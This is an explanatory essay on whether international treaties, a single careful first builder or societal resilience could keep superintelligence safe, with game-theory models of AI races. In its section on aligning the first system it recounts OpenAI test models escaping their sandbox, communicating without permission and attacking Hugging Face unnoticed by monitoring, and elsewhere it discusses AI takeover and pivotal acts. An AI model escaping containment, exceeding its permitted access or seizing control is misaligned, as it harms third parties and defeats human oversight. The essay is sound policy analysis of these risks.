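# Can international cooperation make superintelligence safe if one actor could build it alone?

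## What the question means

Under proposals for international cooperation on superintelligence, states would jointly limit, supervise or carry out the building of AI systems far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. A single company or government with enough chips, money and skilled staff could build one without anyone else's consent. The case for cooperation is that even if that developer made its own system safe, everyone would still be at risk unless all other parties did the same or built nothing, including those that start years later or work in secret.

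In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two ways in which one state's project endangers the rest. The state may lose control of its AI in the rush to get ahead, which would leave nobody safe, or it may keep control and could then dictate terms to its rivals.

The question of whether cooperation could close the gap is about a regime, meaning the rules, checks, penalties and institutions that states use to govern a technology jointly. The nuclear regime, for example, consists of a treaty, an inspection agency, export controls and the prospect of sanctions. The voluntary accord that American technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 falls well short of that. It binds no other country and, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), mentions no consequences for a company that breaks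 it.

### The terms

Superintelligence has no agreed test. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, define it in a few different ways, though the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. An inspector could not enforce "vastly better" or "nearly all" as they stand. A workable rule needs something inspectors can count, usually chips or arithmetic operations.

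Official US usage has made the term "superintelligence" easier to misread. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump also gave the science adviser Michael Kratsios 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, a period that ended in late November. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the old statutory definition, which includes any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set.

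Agencies mix the two names, sometimes on one web page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". This can confuse readers of policy documents. For example, in early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the federal definition would mean banning all AI, including spam filters. Spelling is the best guide to which meaning is intended, because the technology industry usually writes the hypothetical system as one word, while the government writes its name for AI in general as two capitalized words.

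Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Safety is broader, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence would still endanger others if its developers intended to subdue them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat rival states and terrorists as threats alongside AI that has escaped human control.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by that speed, by the fraction of it that they achieve in practice and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents working at 40 percent of top speed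 for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand would take a little under three years to reach the same total. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule such as monitoring or prohibition applies. Such a threshold is therefore hard to police without some idea of how many chips each party has and how long it has been running them.

### Three ways to build alone

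"Building it unilaterally" can describe three quite different situations, and a regime that copes with one may be useless in another.

An open leader builds superintelligence without hiding it, and no international agreement in force forbids this. The leading AI companies of late 2026 are all in this position. They usually argue that abstaining would achieve little. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, but he also called building it too fast reckless. An international regime can restrain an open leader only if the leader, or its government, accepts limits that may cause it to lose its lead. Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees little reason for the United States to do so, because Washington can regulate its own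 companies whenever it chooses.

A covert builder is an actor that joins an agreement and secretly breaks it. Whether the agreement can stop such a builder depends on verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, and on breakout time, the time between a party's decision to break the agreement and its reaching the forbidden capability. If inspectors need six months to notice a violation and the other members need six more to respond, an agreement with a breakout time of nine months fails. States must also be willing to accept the verification methods. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to its training processes.

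An outside builder is a state or group that never joined the agreement. It has no obligation to accept inspections, so members have to influence it from outside, by offering inducements, making threats or denying it the means to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues rely largely on denial to stop terrorists. Under their proposal, governments would track high-end chips, curb smuggling and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.

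Two Chinese releases of 2026 show the limits of trying to deny other actors the means to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot AI planned Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which companies and governments can adapt and run on their own systems. Other actors can download such a model's weights for free, so they don't need to steal them. Gul (2026) reported in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Controls on Nvidia's exports would therefore not have stopped it. Neither model is anywhere near superintelligence, but they suggest that an outside builder need not start from nothing.

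A party can also change positions. A member that withdraws from a treaty with due notice becomes an outside builder without having cheated.

### Two meanings of "ensure"

Making superintelligence safe could mean guaranteeing its safety. The guarantee would have to cover every builder for as long as anyone knows how to build it, which is a very long time because that knowledge fits on a hard drive. In a weaker sense, it could mean greatly reducing the risk for a limited period.

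Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between reducing the risk for a time and removing it permanently. If the chance of someone building superintelligence dangerously were 10 percent a year without an agreement and 1 percent with one, the agreement would cut the cumulative risk over ten years from about 65 percent to about 10 percent. Over fifty years, though, even 1 percent a year adds up to about 40 percent. Such an agreement is worth having if people use the time to make the later years safer, for instance by solving alignment. If the risk instead stayed at 1 percent a year indefinitely, someone would almost certainly build superintelligence dangerously in the end.

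Two recent positions differ mainly on how much time would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and that how AI is built matters enormously because a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes Amodei to think that a slowdown at home could make the risks very small, while granting that Amodei never quite says so. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary.

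Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and believes that superintelligence can be built safely. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If it needs only an extra year of care, one country's lead might be long enough to allow that, but no lead that anyone has measured would cover a decade of work.

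### Asteroids and smallpox

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global public goods, has terms for the difference between building superintelligence and preventing it. Global public goods are benefits that no country can be shut out of and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a short essay in Resources from the time of the Kyoto climate treaty, sorts them by whose effort decides the outcome.

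Deflecting an asteroid is a "single best effort" problem because one successful project would save everybody. If astronomers found a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, a single capable country would have enough reason to pay for the project alone. Barrett concludes that international cooperation "would not even be needed".

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, meaning that everyone's safety depended on the least careful or least able participant. When the campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year. Success required the active help of every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around him, the efforts of all the other countries would not have been enough. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could repeat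 the eradication if one of the countries were a failed state.

The best-equipped party can be the first to build superintelligence without anyone's help, just as it could deflect an asteroid alone. But preventing a dangerous build depends on every party that could attempt one, much as eradicating smallpox depended on every country, because a single failure can undo everyone else's restraint.

Neither comparison is exact. Deflecting an asteroid threatens nobody, but a state that succeeds in building superintelligence may alarm its rivals. The smallpox comparison makes cooperation look too easy in one way, because each country gained by helping to eradicate the disease so long as all the others helped too. With superintelligence, the reward for breaking ranks may be greatest when everyone else holds back, since the violator then has no competitor. This makes the problem similar to "mutual restraint",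 another of the types in Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, which concerns what states agree not to do. But the comparison also makes cooperation look harder than it is, because smallpox could survive in any country too poor or too chaotic to fight it. Only a party with great resources can build superintelligence, at least at first, which means far fewer parties have to cooperate.

Barrett's essay also offers a test for climate treaties that suits AI treaties well. A treaty has to attract wide participation, give its members reasons to comply, and demand enough that full compliance would solve the problem. Kyoto failed on all three. The United States stayed out, Canada joined but exceeded its limit by more than 30 percent, and global emissions would have kept rising even if everyone had complied. An AI treaty without wide participation leaves nonmembers free to build superintelligence, and one that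 gives members too little reason to comply encourages them to build it secretly. If the treaty's limits are too loose, a leading actor can sign it and openly build superintelligence in a dangerous way without breaking it.

### Who could build it in late 2026

According to Gul, by late November 2026 the frontier was largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms were producing competitive models. The newest estimate of the gap, from Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

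Most other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, which is compatible with a lag of several months.

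The gap between leaders and followers depends a good deal on the task. Kimi K3 beat the best models then available from Anthropic and OpenAI in a July ranking of front-end coding, but it trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The measured gap may also be a poor guide to a leader's real advantage, because CAISI compared publicly released models and so left out whatever companies keep to themselves. Followers may be keeping up partly by using the leaders' models. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. If distillation is a large part of how followers keep up, a developer that kept its strongest system private might stay ahead for longer than the published lags imply.

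High costs keep the number of frontier AI developers small for now. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that future frontier models could need $100 billion in capital per training run, which few companies or governments could raise. The institute also says that the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and that private companies make most of the consequential decisions. A regime would therefore have to bind two states and perhaps a few dozen firms at first, and more parties as the cost of a given capability fell.

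### The evidence

Nobody has tried a regime for superintelligence, so all the evidence on whether one would work is indirect. Strategic arguments address whether cooperation is necessary, or whether a local solution (making one AI system safe) could lead to a global one (ensuring that no AI anywhere is catastrophically dangerous). Mathematical models of races and treaties show what follows from assumptions about speed, secrecy and penalties, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Draft treaties and plans for joint institutions let people look for loopholes before anyone signs. Deterrence studies and war games examine what states might do to a violator, though players in a war game don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

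The technical evidence is firmer and narrower. Engineers can test whether an inspector could work out what a declared chip (one whose location inspectors know) is doing. Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips put bounds on how many could be hidden from inspectors. The history of arms control includes cases of states keeping and breaking such promises, though most of the weapons were harder to copy than software. The diplomatic record and opinion surveys up to December 2026 help show whether governments, companies and voters would accept such measures. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis.

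## Whether the first builder could protect everyone from later builders

Most AI safety research tries to make a single system safe. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) pointed out in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that these local solutions do nothing about the systems other people build. They found far fewer proposals for global solutions, which would cover every AI on Earth.

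If one builder finds a way to make AI safe, that solution could protect everyone in two ways. It could spread to all the other builders, for example through an international agreement. Or the first AI could become the only power in the world and prevent rivals from appearing, in which case no international agreement would be needed.

### Four kinds of global solution

Turchin and colleagues sorted the global proposals mainly by how many advanced AIs would exist. Proposals in the first group would prevent any from being built, through a ban or a shortage of something AI developers need. The scarcest input they found was chip factories, of which the world then had around 200. They thought only a powerful world government could enforce a ban. They rejected the whole group, arguing that giving up the benefits of AI would be unethical and that the pressure to build it was too strong.

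In the second group, the first superintelligence prevents the creation of any others. In the third, many AIs watch one another and stop any rogue, much as an immune system stops a cancerous cell. Together they would be far more intelligent than any single rogue, but a rogue might still kill everybody through a quick, local act, such as releasing an engineered virus, before the rest could react. In the fourth group, humans become part of the AI, for instance through brain implants or as digital copies of their minds. The technology for copying minds is a long way off, and a more powerful AI that no longer needed its human parts might arise inside such a system.

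All four groups need somebody to find dangerous projects and stop them. A first builder acting without a treaty would therefore have to do both the inspection and the enforcement itself.

### The plan for a single careful builder

Three terms are common in discussions of this plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making power at the top, whether a government or an AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a "pivotal act", a phrase associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a single act that changes the world enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

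People use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control of the world forever or only preventing any other AI from doing so for the foreseeable future. A reader drew this distinction in a comment on the online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Preventing other AIs from gaining control might be much easier.

The plan is attractive because it needs no one's consent and the world would have to trust only one team to be careful. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the first team might also be the most careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programmes took more chances. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and workers in India dropped explosives while assembling the country's first device. A few anecdotes don't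 establish a pattern, but if later AI projects would also be less careful than the first, everyone would have an interest in preventing them.

The alternative may be worse, too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which more and more people own AIs that obey them and can improve themselves. Eventually a vicious owner orders an attack while better people still hope for peace. The essay concludes that the first group to control such an AI will probably attempt a pivotal act before others catch up, even if doing so is risky.

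For the plan to work, five conditions must hold. The first system must be aligned, its builder's lead must last, and the system must be able to stop other projects. Its owners must be willing and permitted to use it for that, and everyone else must find the result acceptable. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the plan would have about a one in three chance of working.

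### Aligning the first system

In July 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, lost control of several of its own models while testing how well they could hack. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside research firms, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 AI agents that had been communicating without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

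OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff who were running the test. The main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July.

Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal but argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products, so the incident is weak evidence about how those products behave. It is better evidence about the situation a first builder would face, because the builder's most powerful system would also start as an unreleased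 model inside the company. The builder would have to be sure that system was aligned before using it to police the world.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable.

### Keeping the lead

The average American lead over China in AI is about seven months. How much that matters depends on how much progress speeds up once AI can do AI research. If it speeds up tenfold for any developer that reaches this point, the leader would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in the seven months before its nearest rival began to accelerate. If progress only doubled in speed, the leader would make 14 months of ordinary progress in that time. A decisive strategic advantage looks plausible in the first case and doubtful in the second.

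Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. But he said this was starting to happen across the industry, and a speed-up that several companies share gives the leader less of an advantage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress but doubt that AI can yet do research on its own. When they had leading AI agents write papers on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly. Both accounts could be right, since AI may save researchers a great deal of time without being able to choose a good research question.

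Leads in some past technological races were very short. Turchin and colleagues note that two inventors filed patent applications for the telephone within three hours of each other in 1876, and that three days decided the 1969 race between the United States and the Soviet Union to bring back material from the Moon. They also argue that if AI progress accelerated slowly, more teams would have time to build a superintelligent AI, so there would be many instead of one.

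Being careful also uses up a lead. A builder that is seven months ahead and spends six of them checking its system has one month left to stop everyone else.

### Stopping the others

Turchin and colleagues imagine a first AI gaining power peacefully, by succeeding commercially or by negotiating so well that every country wants its help in settling disputes. They also cite a distinction between proactive systems, which prevent other AIs from being created, and reactive ones, which allow other AIs but limit the danger they pose. An AI that was very good at designing weapons or planning wars might be enough if a superpower controlled it, even if it wasn't a superintelligence that improves itself.

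If an American AI had to prevent the creation of another AI in China, international law might treat its action as an act of war. China would also have no reason to wait for the American AI to act. Turchin and colleagues think that other countries might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to stop such a system from being built, and sabotage would be a milder option. Because an AI programmed to take over the world would provoke other countries long before it worked, its builder would have to keep the plan secret from foreign intelligence services until it was too late for them to respond.

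*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also objects that an institution's willingness to carry out a pivotal act is itself harmful, and that this harm could outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act from happening. The essay still favours a large change of course for humanity, but one that more actors bring about together, with more coordination and less extreme risk.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed limiting the enforcing AI to make it less frightening. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. Critics replied that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Turchin and colleagues add that creating it might take a united world government.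 Such a government could presumably enforce a treaty without the Nanny.

### Whether the owners would and could

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building them. A company with a superintelligence might be just as reluctant to stop later builders, or its government might forbid it to do so.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to build superintelligence first, explicitly rejects the version of this plan in which a company rushes to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for Anthropic to publish its safety methods so that competitors can adopt them, and to attract recruits and customers with responsible practices that other companies then feel pressure to match. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company,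 but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Even if the strategy influences commercial competitors, it is unlikely to influence a secret military project, which doesn't depend on customers.

Owners willing to stop others would still need legal authority. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online analysis of how aligned AIs might counter hostile ones, observes that an AI that follows its owners' intentions has to obey the law if its owners do. An AI working for a private security company could protect its clients' systems but do little outside them. A police AI could act only within its own country, and only after someone had broken the law. An army or a security service could do more abroad, at the risk of starting a war.

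An argument in the same analysis seriously weakens the case for doing without a regime. Governments can already block a domestic AI project if they have the political support, and without that support nobody can legally block one. Owning an aligned superintelligence doesn't change either fact. A company could hand its system to its government, which has more legal room to act. But even a government has no authority over projects in another country without that country's agreement, which a treaty would provide. Without that agreement, the government would have to use force to stop them.

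### Living under the first builder

Even if every step so far had succeeded, humanity would depend on the first builder's aims. Turchin and colleagues argue that a method that could align any AI would also let the AI's creator give it a dangerous, selfish goal.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives two reasons to expect that the first superintelligence would take orders from a small group. People in charge of advanced AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the combined values of humanity. They will also probably find it easier to build an AI that follows instructions than one that acts on good values of its own. Outsiders would then have to hope that the group and its successors were benevolent and stayed that way.

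The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) asks why superintelligence would concentrate power so much more than earlier technologies did. Part of the answer is that rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall and workers can strike. A ruler whose AI did all their jobs would have much less to fear from them.

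Someone who believes that uncontrolled competition will end in extinction can reasonably answer that being ruled by flawed people is better than being dead. The builder might also only prevent rival projects, the milder of the two senses of a pivotal act. But outsiders couldn't hold it to that. Preventing every rival project would take surveillance of the world's data centres and a readiness to use force, and a builder with both could demand whatever else it wanted. A promise of restraint would do very little to reassure a government in Beijing, or one in Washington if the builder were Chinese. Governments that expect to lose their independence have the most reason to attack the project early or to race against it, which makes the earlier steps harder.

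An international authority would also concentrate power. Turchin and colleagues say that a UN agency strong enough to control AI would amount to a world government designed to contain it. States could at least negotiate the authority's rules and voting rights while they still had bargaining power. They could not do this with a first builder that already had a decisive advantage.

### Defending instead of preventing

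A careful first builder could also leave its rivals alone and help everyone defend themselves against whatever those rivals build. This avoids the act of war and much of the concentration of power, but it works only if good AIs can defend against bad ones.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios the first builder couldn't protect everyone from later builders. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work humans can.) Attacking may be easier than defending, and a good AGI may lack the resources it needs. People may also not trust it enough to let it do what effective defence requires, which may include preventing bad AGIs from being created.

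Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, a more resilient society or global coordination would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent the creation of all AGIs, rely on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely to happen. His argument therefore counts against relying on a careful first builder, but it doesn't give much support to a treaty.

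*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* is slightly more hopeful. It agrees that an attacker has a built-in advantage, because it needs only one success while the defender has to protect many weak points. An attacking AI can also steal money and break into computers, whereas a law-abiding defender has to ask permission. But the defender has some advantages too, including public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. The paper recommends layers of imperfect defences, so that one layer catches what another misses. These might include screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring networks for unusual activity.

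Suppose, for illustration, that three independent layers of defence each miss one attack in ten. Only one attack in a thousand would then get through all three. But under what the analysis calls the "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. Suppose there are ten such domains and the defence has a 95 percent chance of holding in each. Its chance of holding in all ten is then only about 60 percent. The analysis rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present, though it describes its estimates as speculative.

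The analysis illustrates layered defence with an invented story about a logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then quietly spreads through connected warehouses. Cybersecurity monitors detect the odd traffic, other monitors detect its unusual use of computing power, and officials shut it down in time. The Hugging Face incident was messier, because a team at OpenAI had seen some of the unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. The fictional AI also moves slowly enough for people to discuss a response, which a faster attacker might not.

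Amodei is more optimistic about defence. He expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, though he also wants legislation and coordination with China because he doesn't think such systems are enough by themselves. He and Byrnes may disagree largely because they have different attacks in mind. AI that finds and fixes software flaws quickly could plausibly defeat most cyberattacks, and a society can survive the few that succeed, but it might not recover from a single engineered pandemic. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* leaves the overall balance uncertain and concludes that humanity might face an existential threat even if researchers solved alignment.

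### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they favour a broad range of defences beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. If they are right about availability, a first builder would have too many rivals to stop, and a treaty would have difficulty stopping them too.

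They also doubt that intelligence turns into power as quickly as the singleton argument requires. They think the speed at which people and organizations change limits AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had laid the groundwork for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. A superintelligence that still had to buy equipment, build factories and persuade people could not take over the world quickly, so others would have time to respond.

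This is a good reason to doubt the fastest scenarios, but the delays slow attackers less than everyone else, because an attacker can ignore most regulations and approvals. For example, a new medicine has to go through clinical trials, while someone releasing a pathogen doesn't have to wait for them.

Resilience is also still mostly a plan. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organization, whose future work includes measuring how to make society more resilient. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes ambitious and concrete discussion of how to build and align AI, but little discussion of how to prepare society for it. The United States may be becoming less resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of the country's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption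 is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

Still, resilience works even when no one knows who the dangerous builder is, an advantage that neither a first builder nor a treaty can offer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. A hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is safer no matter who launched it. But a society can recover only from attacks that most of its people survive, and protecting them from anything worse requires stopping a dangerous system before it acts.

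## What mathematical models say about races and treaties

If other builders chose to hold back, nobody would have to stop them by force. Theorists can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when holding back would be in a builder's own interest. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. These models leave out most of what real governments consider, and many of their numbers are illustrative. They are most useful for working out which assumptions lead to a race and which make an agreement stable.

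### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

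A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the team's "enmity" if another team builds a safe AI. A team with zero enmity doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level s, their enmity is e, and capabilities range evenly from 0 to μ. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or teams choose complete safety (s = 1) if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because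 cutting safety seldom changes who wins when capabilities differ widely.

The formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

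Surprisingly, the modeled race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. This is a problem for a treaty with inspections, because inspectors have to collect this kind of information. If inspections revealed that two rivals were almost equally capable and the agreement then collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than if there had been no inspections.

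Adding teams nearly always increases the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take chances in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which may not be true of superintelligence. They also assume that only the winner's AI matters, so a careless team that finishes second does no harm. Their model therefore helps explain why the first builder might be reckless, but it leaves out the danger from later builders.

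### One mistake among many builders

A builder can cause a disaster without being hostile or selfish. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this as an example of what happens when any member of a group can act alone.

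In their model, N people all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of an action with some random error. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of acting. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 percent in a group of four and 97 percent in a group of 20.

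Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by talking to the others, deferring to them or demanding stronger evidence. In one of their examples, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. If 20 states all had to ratify a treaty, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the treaty would have only a 36 percent chance of coming into force.

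*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, including tribal loyalty, lost funding and imprisonment, so there may be too little unilateral action. This is a fair defence of dissenting scientists, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, where investors and governments often reward companies for pressing ahead.

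The same formula can show how the danger from many builders adds up over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 20 potential builders and that each has a 2 percent chance a year of building a dangerous superintelligence, independently of the others. Over ten years that makes 200 separate chances for something to go wrong. The probability that nothing does is 0.98^200, or about 2 percent. A regime could improve the odds by reducing the number of builders, making each one safer, or both:

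| Potential builders | Yearly chance of a dangerous build by each | Chance of no dangerous build in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 95% |

Nobody has measured these inputs, but the calculation shows how much one exception can raise the risk. If one outside builder with a 2 percent yearly risk were added to the five careful builders in the last row, the chance of ten safe years would fall from 95 percent to 78 percent.

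The result also depends heavily on the assumption that builders fail independently. If all 20 builders in the first row relied on the same methods, so that they all failed in the same years or not at all, the chance of ten safe years would be 82 percent instead of 2 percent. Competition lowers that chance, because one builder's haste can make the others hurry too.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether states would accept limits on building superintelligence depends on what each could gain by breaking them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the following illustrative payoffs, with country A's first in each pair:

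| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B holds back, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0 each.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, also known as a stag hunt. Here each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Their payoffs are:

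| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They argue that if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as those who say the United States must race believe, then winning would be dangerous for the same reason. The greater the advantage, the greater the risk of a pre-emptive attack by rivals, loss of control, and rule by the few people in charge.

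In a trust dilemma, a state that believes its rival is complying has no reason to cheat, so verification can sustain restraint without added penalties. If t is the probability that the other side is holding back, then in the table above holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is therefore better whenever t is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspectors don't have to be perfect to give each side that much confidence.

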